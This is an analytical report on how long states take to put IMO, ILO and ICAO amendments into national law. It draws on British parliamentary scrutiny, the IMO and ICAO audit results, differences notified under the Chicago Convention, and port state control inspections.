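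When the Lords debated the draft on 2 May 2023, Baroness Scott of Needham Market proposed a motion regretting "a 20-year delay in the implementation of vital international safety resolutions". Hansard's *Merchant Shipping (Fire Protection) Regulations 2023* (2023) records that she supported the regulations themselves and withdrew the motion at the end of the debate.

Her figure of twenty years fits only the oldest resolutions, if any. Vere dated the latest changes to 2020, which makes them about three years late. Lord Greenway, another speaker, dated the first change to 2004, and the others fall in between. If he meant the year IMO adopted it, twenty years is too long even for that change, because a SOLAS amendment takes at least 18 months to become binding. The domestic lag would then be less than 18 years.

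Calculating the average lag for all 20 amendments would require the date each one entered into force. But the debate shows how a long lag can build up. The 2003 regulations did not update automatically, and ministers did not replace them for two decades. The 2023 regulations do update automatically for most of the fire chapter, through a dynamic reference.

### Why it took so long

Robert Courts told the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee that the delays came from the technical difficulty of the work, a shortage of specialists and IMO's steady output of new rules, not from any decision that the rules were unimportant. The department also had a heavy load of other work, and by mid-October 2021 it had produced about 17% of all government legislation that year. While Britain was in the European Union, EU rules often went first because the EU could bring proceedings against late member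 states. More recently, Brexit and the coronavirus pandemic had taken up officials' time.

Brexit and the pandemic cannot have created the backlog, because the department drew up its list of 40 entries before the referendum of June 2016. They may help explain why it missed its first deadline, at the end of 2020. Technical difficulty explains some delay on every rule, but several of these gaps were more than twice as long as the two years Courts estimated for one instrument.

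The priority given to EU law better explains the delays in the early years. IMO cannot penalise a government that is late, so a department with too few lawyers had good reason to deal with EU deadlines first. The staff shortage then meant that lower-priority maritime amendments waited several years.

In the 2023 debate Vere added another cause, the time that Parliament has to consider regulations. This can't account for much of the delay to the last three instruments on the list, because all three used the negative procedure, under which regulations take effect without a vote unless either House rejects them. Two had not yet reached public consultation when she announced that the deadline would be missed.

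The department's remedies included three more maritime lawyers, extra economists and more training for officials. A new board began reviewing the whole programme every quarter and reporting to ministers and the department's senior managers. Courts believed that such oversight would have caught the delay to the aircraft order. He suspected that officials had written to other bodies and waited too long for replies. Vere later said that officials were also planning for amendments that governments were still negotiating at the IMO.

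The effect of these measures is hard to judge. The department had completed its 45 packages by November 2021, so much of the catching up came before the new board could have made a difference. Clearing the last 13 instruments then took up to three years instead of the planned two. The committee welcomed the plan but worried that knowledge would be lost when the people responsible moved on. It also noted that the official in charge of the department's secondary legislation could not say what share of her time the role took.

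### New arrears since 2024

The UK now has a new but much smaller backlog. Part of it comes from the Maritime Labour Convention, a treaty on seafarers' working conditions under another UN agency, the International Labour Organization (ILO). During the pandemic, travel restrictions kept many seafarers on board for months longer than they expected, and some could not get medical care or go ashore. In response, the ILO's annual conference approved eight amendments on 6 June 2022, which entered into force on 23 December 2024.

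British law or practice already covered four of the amendments, including those requiring free drinking water and protective equipment that fits. Two others, which give crews internet access and a balanced diet, needed new regulations. The Department for Transport acknowledges "with regret" in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (Maritime Labour Convention and Miscellaneous Amendments)* (2026) that these regulations were about 14 months late.

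Governments had 30 months between the adoption of these amendments and their entry into force, so the UK's delay was not due to the short lead times that Vere had told the committee in 2023 were common. The department opened its public consultation only on 11 December 2024, twelve days before the deadline.

A legal error then added to the delay. Ministers sent a draft to Parliament in September 2025, and the committees that check such drafts cleared it on the 16th. A later review found that the draft did not cite all the legal powers it needed. In a letter to the House of Commons transport committee, *The Merchant Shipping (Maritime Labour Convention and Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2025*, shipping minister Mather (2025) apologised for the error and wrote that the department's efforts to improve its regulations had "not yet delivered the level of improvement we need". A new draft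 went to Parliament on 27 January 2026, and the final regulations followed in March.

Brexit caused some of the newer delay by ending ministers' broad power under the European Communities Act 1972 to implement EU obligations, which included many shipping rules. According to the UK government's *Maritime international conventions factsheet*, the loss left ministers unable to implement all the amendments they could foresee. The Employment Rights Act 2025 supplied new powers, and the department left the last two labour amendments for a separate instrument under that act. One requires recruitment agencies to tell seafarers what protection they have if an agency or shipowner fails to meet its obligations, and the other concerns documents that prove a ship's financial security.

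These two duties may still be missing from British law. Another instrument on the labour convention, the UK Parliament's *Merchant Shipping (Maritime Labour Convention) (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2026* (2026), appeared in June 2026 under the negative procedure, which does not require Parliament's approval. The factsheet states that regulations made under the new powers need that approval before they take effect, so this instrument probably does not rely on them. Even if it covers the two duties, they arrived almost 18 months late.

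The duty to report lost containers is the other new case of late adoption. But about twenty IMO resolutions took effect in Britain on time around 1 January 2026. A typical amendment now seems far less likely to be late than in 2017, and the known delays last one or two years instead of five or more. Most of the remaining delays involve rules that need new regulations because a dynamic reference does not cover them.

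### Why Britain cannot stand for every country

Britain's delays depend partly on its own circumstances, including old regulations with fixed references, competition from EU law and the loss of a legal power after Brexit. Malta, which faced the same labour amendments, issued its rules on 4 February 2025, six weeks after the amendments entered into force and more than a year before Britain, according to Fenech's *MS Notice 190*. When a member of the Lords committee asked Courts why other nations found it easier to legislate quickly, he could not say, but suggested that they might have more resources or lighter burdens.

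The British evidence also exists because the committee demanded a list, questioned ministers when dates slipped and published the letters. A government that nobody questions could be further behind without any public record of it. The table is also biased towards long delays, because most of its rows come from a list of overdue instruments. It shows how long a delay can last in a country with experienced officials and an active parliament, but not how long a typical amendment takes, even in Britain.

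## How common is late implementation among maritime states?

Nearly every maritime state that IMO audits has some gap in its shipping legislation, and late implementation of amendments is one of the main reasons. It is much harder to say how often states implement a typical amendment late. The evidence comes from the IMO Member State Audit Scheme, which has been compulsory since 2016. IMO (2026) announced in August that it had completed the first cycle, auditing 168 states, or 94% of its members.

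The newest analysis covers 112 of those audits, from 2016 to 2024. Governments discussed it in July 2026 at the IMO's implementation sub-committee. The analysis identified five areas of recurring problems and four groups of root causes, according to InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments, 12th Session (III 12)* (2026), a trade association's account of the meeting.

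IMO's earlier analysis covered 68 audits from 2016 to 2019. Auditors recorded at least one problem with legislation in 65 of them. IMO concluded that one of the main legislative difficulties was that states were late to promulgate (formally make and publish as law) amendments they had tacitly accepted.

### How an audit works

IMO (2025) sets out the current rules in a resolution, *Framework and Procedures for the IMO Member State Audit Scheme*, which replaced the first cycle's version in mid-2026. Governments nominate the auditors, who must act independently of their own state and the one they are auditing. They interview officials, read documents and watch some of the authority's work. They check whether the state has passed and enforces the laws it needs, and how it supervises any outside organisation that surveys ships on its behalf. The audit covers treaties on safety, pollution, seafarers'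 training, collisions, ship measurement and load limits.

Auditors record a "finding" when they have objective evidence that a state does not comply with a mandatory requirement of a treaty or of the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, which sets out how states should carry out their treaty duties. An "observation" concerns one of the code's non-mandatory provisions. A state can therefore receive a finding for not writing a binding amendment into national law, even if the amendment is minor.

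Before the visit, the state completes a questionnaire that includes a question about how it brings treaty amendments into national law. The suggested content for the answer includes how the state deals with tacit amendments and whether it has a simplified process for them. The question does not cover how long the state took to bring any particular amendment into law.

After the visit, the state draws up a plan to correct the problems. The state itself also identifies the root causes that appear in the final report. The resolution sets these time limits:

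| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice of the audit | At least 18 months before it |
| Plan to correct the problems | 90 days after the state receives the agreed interim report |
| Correcting the problems | Three years after the audit |
| Follow-up check | Three to four years after the audit, at the latest |
| Audit of every member state | Once in each cycle of up to nine years |

A state can therefore take up to three years to adopt a missing law after an audit finds the gap and still meet the scheme's deadlines. It remains in breach of the treaty during that time.

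All member governments receive the final report, but the public can read it only if the audited state agrees. IMO also publishes summaries of groups of audits without naming the states, so it is difficult to tell which countries are prompt. For example, three of the first 68 audits recorded no problem with legislation, but the summaries do not identify those states.

### What the auditors found

The 68 audits produced 1,167 findings, an average of about 17 each, and 107 observations. IMO counted 76 instances of laws that states had not promulgated, 67 of too few staff and 48 of authorities with no legal basis for enforcement. Britain has this last problem with the rule on lost containers. Missing laws outnumbered audits, so at least one audit found more than one.

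In July 2024 IMO's sub-committee considered a later analysis of 82 audits, covering 2016 to 2022. According to IMO (2024), 42% of the findings concerned states' duties towards ships under their own flag. Another 27% came under "common areas", which include legislation, record-keeping and reporting to IMO. The remaining findings concerned states' duties as coastal states (16%) and port states (15%). These percentages are the same as in the analysis of 68 audits.

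The main flag-state findings were that states had not turned their policies into national laws and guidance, or had not made anyone responsible for keeping policies up to date. On enforcement, auditors found missing legal provisions, missing internal instructions and too few staff. Many findings also concerned penalties too light to discourage violations. A state with such penalties may have put an amendment into national law on time, but a shipowner might still find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply.

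Most of the problems classed as "legislation" are probably failures to transpose IMO rules, although the label could cover many other faults and the rules involved may be old or new. IMO's *Seventh Consolidated Audit Summary Report*, which draws lessons from nine audits completed in 2022 and 2023, describes its category on legal systems as dealing mainly with incorporating mandatory IMO rules into national law.

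The pattern appears to have lasted throughout the first cycle. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* describes the first analysis, which IMO's environment committee backed in November 2020, in much the same terms as InterManager describes the latest one. Both analyses identified five main areas of recurring problems and four main areas of root causes. However, the number of areas may simply come from the established method IMO used throughout, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems.

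The latest analysis also leaves out a third of the audits. The sub-committee has asked IMO's secretariat to analyse the other first-cycle audits in the same way.

### How many amendments are late?

The figure of 65 audits out of 68 suggests that almost all states are late with at least one amendment. It does not show that they are late with most amendments, because an audit covers many requirements and one missing law is enough for a finding.

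Suppose a state must keep 100 separate requirements in national law, and each has a 3% chance of being absent on the day of the audit. If the gaps are independent, the chance that at least one requirement is absent is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is close to the 96% of audits in which IMO recorded a legislative problem, even though the state in the example has, on average, 97% of the requirements in place.

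The true share of missing requirements could be well above 3%. Gaps are unlikely to be independent, because a ministry with no specialist lawyer will probably miss many amendments at once. If a few states have most of the gaps, the average share has to be higher for nearly every state to have at least one. But states may have to keep several hundred requirements up to date, in which case a smaller share would be enough to leave nearly every state with a gap. The United Kingdom alone identified 381 outstanding amendments in 2017.

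The count of 76 missing laws also doesn't show how common late implementation is, because one missing law may represent a single amendment or ten years of them. One set of British fire regulations covered that much when it brought 20 IMO resolutions into national law.

The audits also miss some delays entirely, because they show only which laws are missing at the time. An amendment could bind a state soon after one audit and enter its law seven years later, shortly before the next. The second audit would find nothing wrong, although the delay was as long as Britain's on drills for entering enclosed spaces. Yet an audit that happened to take place during a two-month delay would record a finding.

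Other findings do not concern amendments. A state may never have written a treaty's original duties into its law, or it may have copied the treaty text without setting the national standards that the text calls for. Governments at the July 2026 meeting set up a group to list all the provisions that IMO's mandatory rules leave "to the satisfaction of the Administration", and to write guidance on them. The Indian Register of Shipping's *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments (III)* (IRClass, 2026) confirms that the group is due to report to the next session. A state could receive a finding on one of these provisions even if it had transposed every amendment on time.

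### Why states are late

Auditors need objective evidence for a finding, but the audited government supplies the explanation. Officials know their ministry better than auditors on a short visit, but they may prefer some explanations to others. A staff shortage is easier to admit than poor planning, and citing one may help a maritime authority ask its finance ministry for money. It may also bring technical assistance, such as training and visiting experts, because IMO uses the audit results to decide where to send it.

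Staff shortages are still probably a real and common cause of delay. The 67 instances of too few staff are consistent with the British evidence and with what Lost-Siemińska reports about overstretched legal drafters. But the audits can't show how much of the delay would disappear if every ministry had enough lawyers.

The scheme partly tests these explanations, because auditors can examine at follow-up whether the state has dealt with the root causes as well as the findings. If a state blamed a lack of lawyers, hired some and still fell behind, it would need another explanation.

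### South Africa's survey rules

*A Critical Review of the Incorporation of SOLAS Survey and Certification Standards* (Metuge, 2017) examines gaps in South African law. It compares the Merchant Shipping Act of 1951 and the regulations under it with the SOLAS rules on surveys, the inspections a ship must pass to receive its safety certificates.

SOLAS and the treaties on pollution and loading once set different dates and intervals for surveys, which delayed ships in port. In 1988 an international conference adopted protocols that put the surveys on a common timetable. Metuge found discrepancies and gaps between South African law and these standards, and recommended amending the act. He was concerned about the competitiveness of South African ports as well as compliance with SOLAS.

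South Africa joined IMO in 1995, has held an elected seat on its council and sends delegates to its working groups. Like Britain, it helps run the international system but still has gaps in its own law.

The study appeared 29 years after the 1988 conference, but the domestic lag may have been shorter, because a state may join a protocol years after its adoption. The rules Metuge examined also came from a protocol, not a tacitly accepted amendment. If auditors found the same gap in a state that had joined the protocol, they could record it as a problem with legislation. IMO's totals would then count it together with failures to implement amendments that had become binding only months before.

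Outdated national law can also affect foreign ships, as Metuge explains. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state can impose rules on the design, construction, equipment or crewing of foreign ships in its territorial sea only if those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. If IMO has changed a standard but national law still contains the old one, the state may find it harder to justify applying the old standard to foreign ships.

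### Continuous monitoring from 2027

The first audit cycle took more than ten years, although the scheme was meant to run in seven-year cycles. InterManager reports that the last audits finished in June 2026, six months late. The second cycle begins in July 2027 and adds continuous monitoring between visits. Each state will enter information about its laws and enforcement on an online platform and update it periodically, and IMO will use it to plan the audits.

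Among states due for audit in the same two-year period, those with the most unresolved problems will go first. States with better results can qualify for a shorter audit, for which IMO averages three percentages:

- the share of applicable treaty obligations for which the state's information indicates compliance
- the share of earlier problems for which it has completed the corrections
- the share of questionnaire answers that indicate compliance

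A state qualifies with an average score of at least 70%. One that scored 90%, 50% and 75% would qualify with an average of about 72%, although it had corrected only half of its earlier problems. Auditors would still have to examine any area where those problems remained. They must also check every state against the part of the code that covers legislation.

The new platform could also help measure the domestic lag. States will compare their national law with IMO's list of treaty obligations, and update the comparison when they write new rules into their legislation. IMO revises the list to include new amendments, and IRClass reports that work is under way to add those that enter into force up to 1 July 2028. If the platform keeps the date of each update, IMO could calculate how late each state was by comparing that date with the date the amendment became binding.

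The result would depend on how promptly and accurately governments report, although IMO plans to verify what they enter. The public will see only graphics showing how fully each state implements the code. But the sub-committee agreed in July 2026 to refine its method of analysis for the second cycle, and it could ask the secretariat to publish typical delays without naming states.

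## Does aviation do better, with shorter deadlines and a right to differ?

States have much the same difficulty keeping their aviation rules up to date as their shipping rules, but a state that falls behind in aviation can stay within the convention by telling ICAO. According to ICAO's audits, between a third and a half of states lack a sound procedure for updating some of their aviation rules. ICAO began monitoring states continuously in 2013, while IMO plans to start in 2027, and ICAO publishes more detailed results. But the results don't show how long a typical amendment takes to enter national law, so we can't tell from them whether aviation is faster.

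### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO has audited states' oversight of aviation safety since 1999 and has reached 187 of its 193 members. The auditors work from a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight areas, such as airworthiness or air navigation services, and to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight, such as legislation or the training of technical staff. The auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory and skip questions that do not apply, which may include those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft.

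The resulting score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*, published in 2025, gives an average of 68.67% for 159 states at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier.

The score measures capability and, like IMO's audits, shows only whether a rule is in place when the auditors check, not how long it took to adopt. The questions also go out of date. Auditors used the 2020 edition until the end of 2024, so they probably missed many failures to adopt the newest amendments. The next edition, which reflects later amendments, was due to apply only to audits that began after 1 July 2025.

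### Keeping regulations current

A third of ICAO's members struggle to set up full procedures for amending their aviation laws or regulations in time to match changes to the annexes. Auditors found that some procedures gave too little detail on how to process ICAO's letters about amendments, left out some of the technical and legal experts, or set no realistic timetable for each step. Some did not cover the whole process, from recognising that a rule needs to change to publishing the new one.

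Many states also lack qualified people to write the rules. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough technical staff, partly because the industry pays more. In shipping, too, governments often blame staff shortages for missing legislation.

The problem is more common in airworthiness, which covers the condition and maintenance of aircraft. About half of states lack working procedures for amending their airworthiness rules, though ICAO assesses this together with the notification of differences, so some of these states may have failed only on notification. Yet airworthiness has the highest average score of the eight areas, at 82.5%, so a state can evidently have good airworthiness rules without a reliable way of revising them.

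Some states save drafting time by adopting or adapting regulations from elsewhere. ICAO reports better results on legislation in states that do this, but 35% of them have no full process for updating those regulations when the annexes change. Without one, a copied regulation goes out of date, just as the fixed references in Irish shipping law do.

The British order on reporting obstacles to aircraft shows how a rule can stall when officials have no timetable. The duty, backed by a £2,500 fine, took effect on 6 September 2021, seven years after investigators recommended it following a helicopter's collision with a crane in London. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *12th Report of Session 2021–22* (2021) called the department's reasons for the delay "unconvincing", particularly for the long gaps between decisions.

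The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee also counted 11 years from an EU regulation of January 2010 on the quality of aeronautical data. Robert Courts, the aviation minister, told the committee that the part on obstacles required action only from 2017. By his account, Britain was about four years late under EU law. The department had planned to submit the change in October 2019 but gave priority to dealing with the collapse of the travel company Thomas Cook and preparing for Brexit. The final legal steps caused little of the delay. *The Air Navigation (Amendment) Order 2021* received the Queen's approval on 21 July, less than seven weeks before the reporting duty began.

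Those deadlines came from the EU and accident investigators, so the case doesn't show how promptly Britain adopts ICAO's amendments. But in 2026 Britain still needed further legislation to match international requirements on how far aircraft can operate from diversion airports, where they can land if they cannot continue. According to Westminster Brief's *Aviation Safety (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), ministers first wanted to remove a criminal sanction that nobody had ever used.

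### How a state can be behind without breaking the treaty

A government in this position can notify ICAO of a difference under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention. It must do so immediately, but the convention sets no limit on how long the difference can last. In a 2016 resolution, ICAO's Assembly asked the Council to urge states to explain why they do not comply and when they will.

Britain was in breach of SOLAS for about seven years because its law lacked the rules on drills for entering enclosed spaces. If those rules had been an ICAO standard, Britain could have complied with the Chicago Convention throughout by promptly giving notice that its law differed. Crews would have been no better protected, but other governments would have known about the gap.

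Some states use differences to cover delays. In 2022, international associations representing manufacturers (ICCAIA), air traffic service providers (CANSO), airlines (IATA), pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) wrote a joint proposal to ICAO's Assembly, *Phased Approach for SARPs Applicability*. It reports that some states had filed differences because they expected their regulations to miss the applicability date. ("SARPs" are ICAO's standards and recommended practices.) Manufacturers and their customers may then need costly changes to aircraft already in service.

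A state can notify ICAO of a difference only if it has found one. To do that, officials must understand the ICAO text, which can be complex, and compare it with both their regulations and actual practice. ICAO found that just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. Some of the others have sound procedures but too few qualified staff to carry them out.

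States must also publish significant differences in their Aeronautical Information Publication, the official guide to flying in a country. Foreign airlines would expect to find them there, but 80% of states have difficulty identifying and publishing them. An airline could therefore plan a flight to ICAO's standard without learning that the local rules or services differ from it.

Between 2022 and 2024, 43% of states used ICAO's online tool for filing differences. States can also file on paper, so some of the other 57% may have done that instead.

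### What can others conclude from a state's silence?

Nearly 40% of audited states lack an effective system for checking their rules and reporting gaps, so a state that reports no gaps may comply or may not have checked.

Suppose that 100 states have to adopt an amendment and half of them miss the applicability date. Sixty states have effective systems and notify ICAO whenever they are late, while the other 40 never do. If lateness is equally common in both groups, 30 of the late states notify ICAO and 20 don't. The 50 states that are on time have nothing to report, so 70 states are silent in total, and 20 of those (about 29%) are late.

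States without an effective system are probably late more often. If three quarters of them miss the date, 30 of the 70 silent states are late, or about 43%. The real share could differ, because the audits don't measure how many states are late and some states with weak systems do send notices. Even so, silence is only weak evidence that a state has adopted an amendment.

Counts of notified differences can also mislead. The Assembly observed in its 2016 resolution that the number had increased, which could mean that states were departing from more standards or that they had become better at reporting. Similarly, a government that reports many differences may know its own rules better than one that reports none.

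The notices could help measure the domestic lag if states gave the dates the resolution asks for. ICAO could compare the applicability date with the date a state planned to comply, and later with the date it withdrew the difference. The results would still leave out states that never realized they were behind.

### Better laws than enforcement

States score higher on their laws than on enforcing them. The table gives ICAO's average scores for four of the eight critical elements.

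| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

Operating regulations contain most of the detail that ICAO's amendments change. Surveillance means checking that airlines, airports and licence holders continue to follow the rules. The last element, resolving safety issues, means acting on the problems the authority finds, including through penalties. Over ten years, states improved their regulations more than four times as much as their ability to resolve safety issues.

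The gap is much wider in some regions. In western and central Africa, the average score for primary legislation rose from about 68% to 83%, which is above the world average, but the score for resolving safety issues reached only 36%. The region's governments have written much of the law they need, but their authorities still have trouble applying it.

The way ICAO updates its scores may explain part of the gap. A state can send new laws and procedures to ICAO's headquarters, where experts can change its scores without a visit. ICAO generally has to visit the country to verify surveillance, so a state that has improved its inspections may wait longer for its score to rise. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the auditors also report specific weaknesses in enforcement. For example, 45% of states have not fully implemented a programme to check that airlines continue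 to comply. About 40% have no working procedures for escalating penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline fails to correct a problem in time.

Many states that have written a new rule into national law may therefore have the legal power to punish an airline but no settled way of using it. Writing rules into national law faster would do little for safety in those states unless their inspectors also had the staff and procedures to enforce them.

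### Deadlines that industry could not meet

ICAO's usual lead time of about eight months suits changes to definitions or procedures better than changes to equipment. ICAO now allows more time for some standards, but airlines, airports and manufacturers have still missed several deadlines.

One of these standards concerns tracking aircraft in distress. It applies to aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kilograms that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2024. In distress, such an aircraft must automatically send information, at least once a minute, from which the airline can work out its position. IATA's *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025), a paper by the airlines' main trade association, traces the requirement through three amendments, with each of the later two partly revising the one before. Even then, not everyone complied,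 and several states granted exemptions.

*Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation* (2022), a paper sponsored by Thailand and the United States, helps explain the difficulty. It describes how standards of this kind depend on several pieces of work that affect one another. Manufacturers have to develop equipment, regulators write requirements and guidance, and service providers introduce new procedures. Distress tracking also needed a new central store for the positions of aircraft in trouble. The paper suggests that ICAO may have misjudged how complex some standards would be to implement. Its other examples include 25-hour cockpit voice recorders and electronic licences for aviation personnel.

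Late national rules can cause some of the industry's delay. The five associations explain that manufacturers cannot start designing and building equipment, or apply for approval, until the national requirements are fully in place. If a standard allows four years and a government spends two of them writing its regulations, manufacturers have two years left. A government can therefore finish its regulations before the applicability date, with no domestic lag, and still leave industry too little time.

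Airports had more than four years to adopt a new system for rating pavements, which compares the load an aircraft puts on a runway with the load the runway can bear. The standard became effective in July 2020 and fully applicable in November 2024. By then, every state had to change systems and every airport had to publish its new ratings. IATA reported in 2025 that some had still not complied.

It expected the same problem with equipment that warns pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of a runway. ICAO's standard requires this equipment on new turbine-engined aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms from 1 January 2026. EU rules had covered the standard since at least 2022, so late legislation would not explain any shortage of equipment in Europe.

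An exemption, unlike a notified difference, releases an airline or aircraft from one of the state's own rules. A state could adopt the distress-tracking rule on time and then exempt most of its airlines. Article 38 covers practices as well as regulations, so exemptions on that scale would arguably require a notice too. ICAO found that 35% of states have difficulty managing exemptions, often because they don't properly assess the risks before granting them.

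### Phased dates and the Assembly's response

The five associations proposed replacing the single applicability date for complex standards with a series of milestones:

1. The standard becomes effective and work begins.
2. States publish detailed ways of complying.
3. Plans for testing and certification are ready.
4. States report progress on testing and certification.
5. Manufacturers publish instructions for installing the equipment.
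6. ICAO has a projected date for full implementation.
7. Implementation is complete, and ICAO reviews the results.

At each milestone, ICAO would learn how far states and companies had progressed and could change the final date. The second milestone would be particularly useful for finding domestic delays, because it would show which governments had not yet told industry how to comply. ICAO's Council and its Air Navigation Commission, which advises it on technical standards, had already called for readiness checks halfway through the lead time.

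Manufacturers and airlines have an interest in later deadlines, and some may also delay investing if they expect ICAO to move a date. The American paper recognises that a fixed date gives people a reason to act and makes them accountable, but agrees that the date must be achievable. Checkpoints could preserve some of this pressure if ICAO published the results and extended a deadline only when evidence showed the work could not be finished on time.

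Changing a date also takes time. Once ICAO has published a date, it needs another amendment to move it, according to the United States paper. Under the Assembly's 2016 resolution, ICAO should not amend any annex more than once in a calendar year. If a checkpoint revealed a problem just after the annual amendment, the formal correction might therefore have to wait a year, and states would then have to update their own regulations again.

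The American paper suggested ways to avoid some of these corrections. ICAO could first issue an untested requirement as a recommended practice, then revise it before making it a standard. It could also split a broad standard into smaller ones with separate dates, so that the most important parts came first. More specific task lists would help governments see what each amendment required.

The proposal for phased dates went to the 2022 Assembly's Executive Committee. The Assembly's Technical Commission discussed related papers, including one from Bangladesh on the difficulty of writing complex standards into national regulations. ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 31* (2022) records the commission's view that work to streamline standard-making should continue. The commission sent four of the papers to expert groups and supported more use of performance-based standards, which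 specify a result and leave the method open. These standards might need fewer amendments as technology changes.

Three years later, IATA was still asking for a mechanism to set realistic dates and adjust them after disruptions such as pandemics, so the 2022 discussions had apparently not produced one. ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission* (2025) records support for setting realistic dates and checking feasibility before adoption, without unnecessarily delaying safety improvements. It records no decision to create the mechanism. The commission also supported clearer guidance on differences and exemptions.

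The 2025 Assembly did reopen one deadline, for replacing halon, a gas used to put out fires in aircraft. Halon damages the ozone layer and is no longer produced, so aviation relies on recycled supplies. An earlier target was to require a substitute in the cargo compartments of new aircraft designs from about 2024. The Assembly told the Council to propose a revised date based on safety, the remaining stocks and progress with alternatives.

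## Does late national law matter if companies comply anyway?

Late national law makes little practical difference for many ships that trade abroad, because foreign inspectors can hold them to the international standard regardless of their own country's law. It matters much more for ferries and other vessels that stay in home waters. The British transport department used the first point to defend its backlog of maritime rules, but a House of Lords committee rejected that defence.

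### Inspection in foreign ports

Port state control gives a shipowner a practical reason to follow a rule that the ship's own country has not yet adopted. Maritime authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). According to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, 27 authorities take part, and each must have ratified the relevant conventions before joining. The agreement's 1996 text, published by the Dutch government (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1996), commits each authority to inspecting foreign merchant ships "without discrimination as to flag". A British ship in Rotterdam therefore has to meet the same standards as a Norwegian one, even if British law is years behind.

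The Maritime and Coastguard Agency describes the inspection procedure in *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026). Each ship's risk rating depends on its type and age, the records of its flag and operator, and any faults inspectors found in the past three years. High-risk ships are due for inspection six months after their last one in the region, standard-risk ships after 12 months and low-risk ships after 36. Inspectors first check the ship's certificates and general condition. They look more closely if they find evidence of a serious problem, or if the ship belongs to a riskier group, such as tankers more than 12 years old.

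If a fault is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, they detain the ship or stop the operation concerned. Repeated detentions lead to a ban from ports throughout the region. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve, and later ones can become permanent. An owner cannot escape a ban by selling the ship or changing its flag.

The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 ship inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one fault in 60% of them, so ships that cross borders clearly don't comply with every rule. But only 688 inspections, about 4%, led to a detention, and authorities banned 19 ships.

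Some ships rarely or never face these checks. British inspectors do not apply port state control to British ships in British ports, so a British ferry that sails only between those ports never meets a foreign inspector. The system also excludes fishing vessels and pleasure craft. Other ships pass through a country's waters without calling at its ports, and the Paris MoU's leaders warn that some of these may be substandard. A low-risk ship that trades abroad could also go three years without an inspection in the region. If its last inspection took place just before an amendment became binding, inspectors there might not check whether it complies with the new rule for nearly three years.

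Inspection rules can also fall behind. The Paris MoU's members adopted their latest amendment in May 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. Britain, however, kept its 2011 list of the conventions that inspectors apply to foreign ships until ministers replaced the regulations in 2026. Hansard's *Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026) records the government telling the Lords that it would now also enforce the conventions added to the list against visiting ships. The old list may have caused few problems, because the added conventions already had separate effect in British law, according to the shipping minister's speech in Hansard's *Draft Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026).

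### Classification societies and aircraft certificates

Classification societies are private organisations that survey ships and set technical standards for them. Many flag states also authorise them to carry out the surveys that treaties require. A large society works for dozens of flag states and generally surveys to the current international text, because a ship certified to an older text could be detained abroad. A shipowner may therefore have to install new equipment before the flag state has finished its regulations.

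Societies see a ship only at surveys, so they can check its equipment better than they can check what its crew does at sea. The quality of their work also varies. The Paris MoU (2021) linked 80 of the 526 detentions in 2019 to the organisations that surveyed ships for flag states. In its report for 2025, the Paris MoU found that inspectors were holding these organisations responsible for more serious faults than in earlier years, and that the quality of some had measurably declined.

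Aircraft makers have a similar reason to follow international standards. The authority in the maker's country approves a new design, and authorities in other countries decide whether to accept that approval before airlines there can register the aircraft. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A maker that built to an outdated national rule could therefore lose foreign customers.

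This pressure has limits, because manufacturers say they often need detailed national requirements before they can design equipment. It also has little effect on compliance with rules on airports, air traffic control or obstacles on the ground, which no manufacturer has to certify for export. There seem to be no published figures on how often aircraft makers comply with an ICAO standard before national law requires it.

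### The dispute over air pollution rules

In 2021, British peers and ministers argued about voluntary compliance when they debated regulations to limit air pollution from ships. The regulations put into British law five sets of amendments to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. One change limited the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% worldwide from January 2020. Others set stricter standards for nitrogen oxides from new engines.

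The department had argued that such legislation was not a priority because ships cross many jurisdictions and their operators tend to comply with IMO's requirements. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee rejected this argument in its *11th Report of Session 2021–22* (July 2021). The committee wrote that inspectors could not enforce the requirements properly in British waters without a national rule. It cited a revised paragraph in the government's own explanatory memorandum, the document that explains a regulation to Parliament.

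Baroness Randerson, a Liberal Democrat peer, went further in a Lords debate on 14 September (Hansard, 2021), saying that the memorandum contradicted the department's statement about compliance. Baroness Vere, the transport minister, had said in her opening speech that compliance with environmental rules at sea was "the norm". In her closing reply, she called the regulations "belt and braces" to a certain extent.

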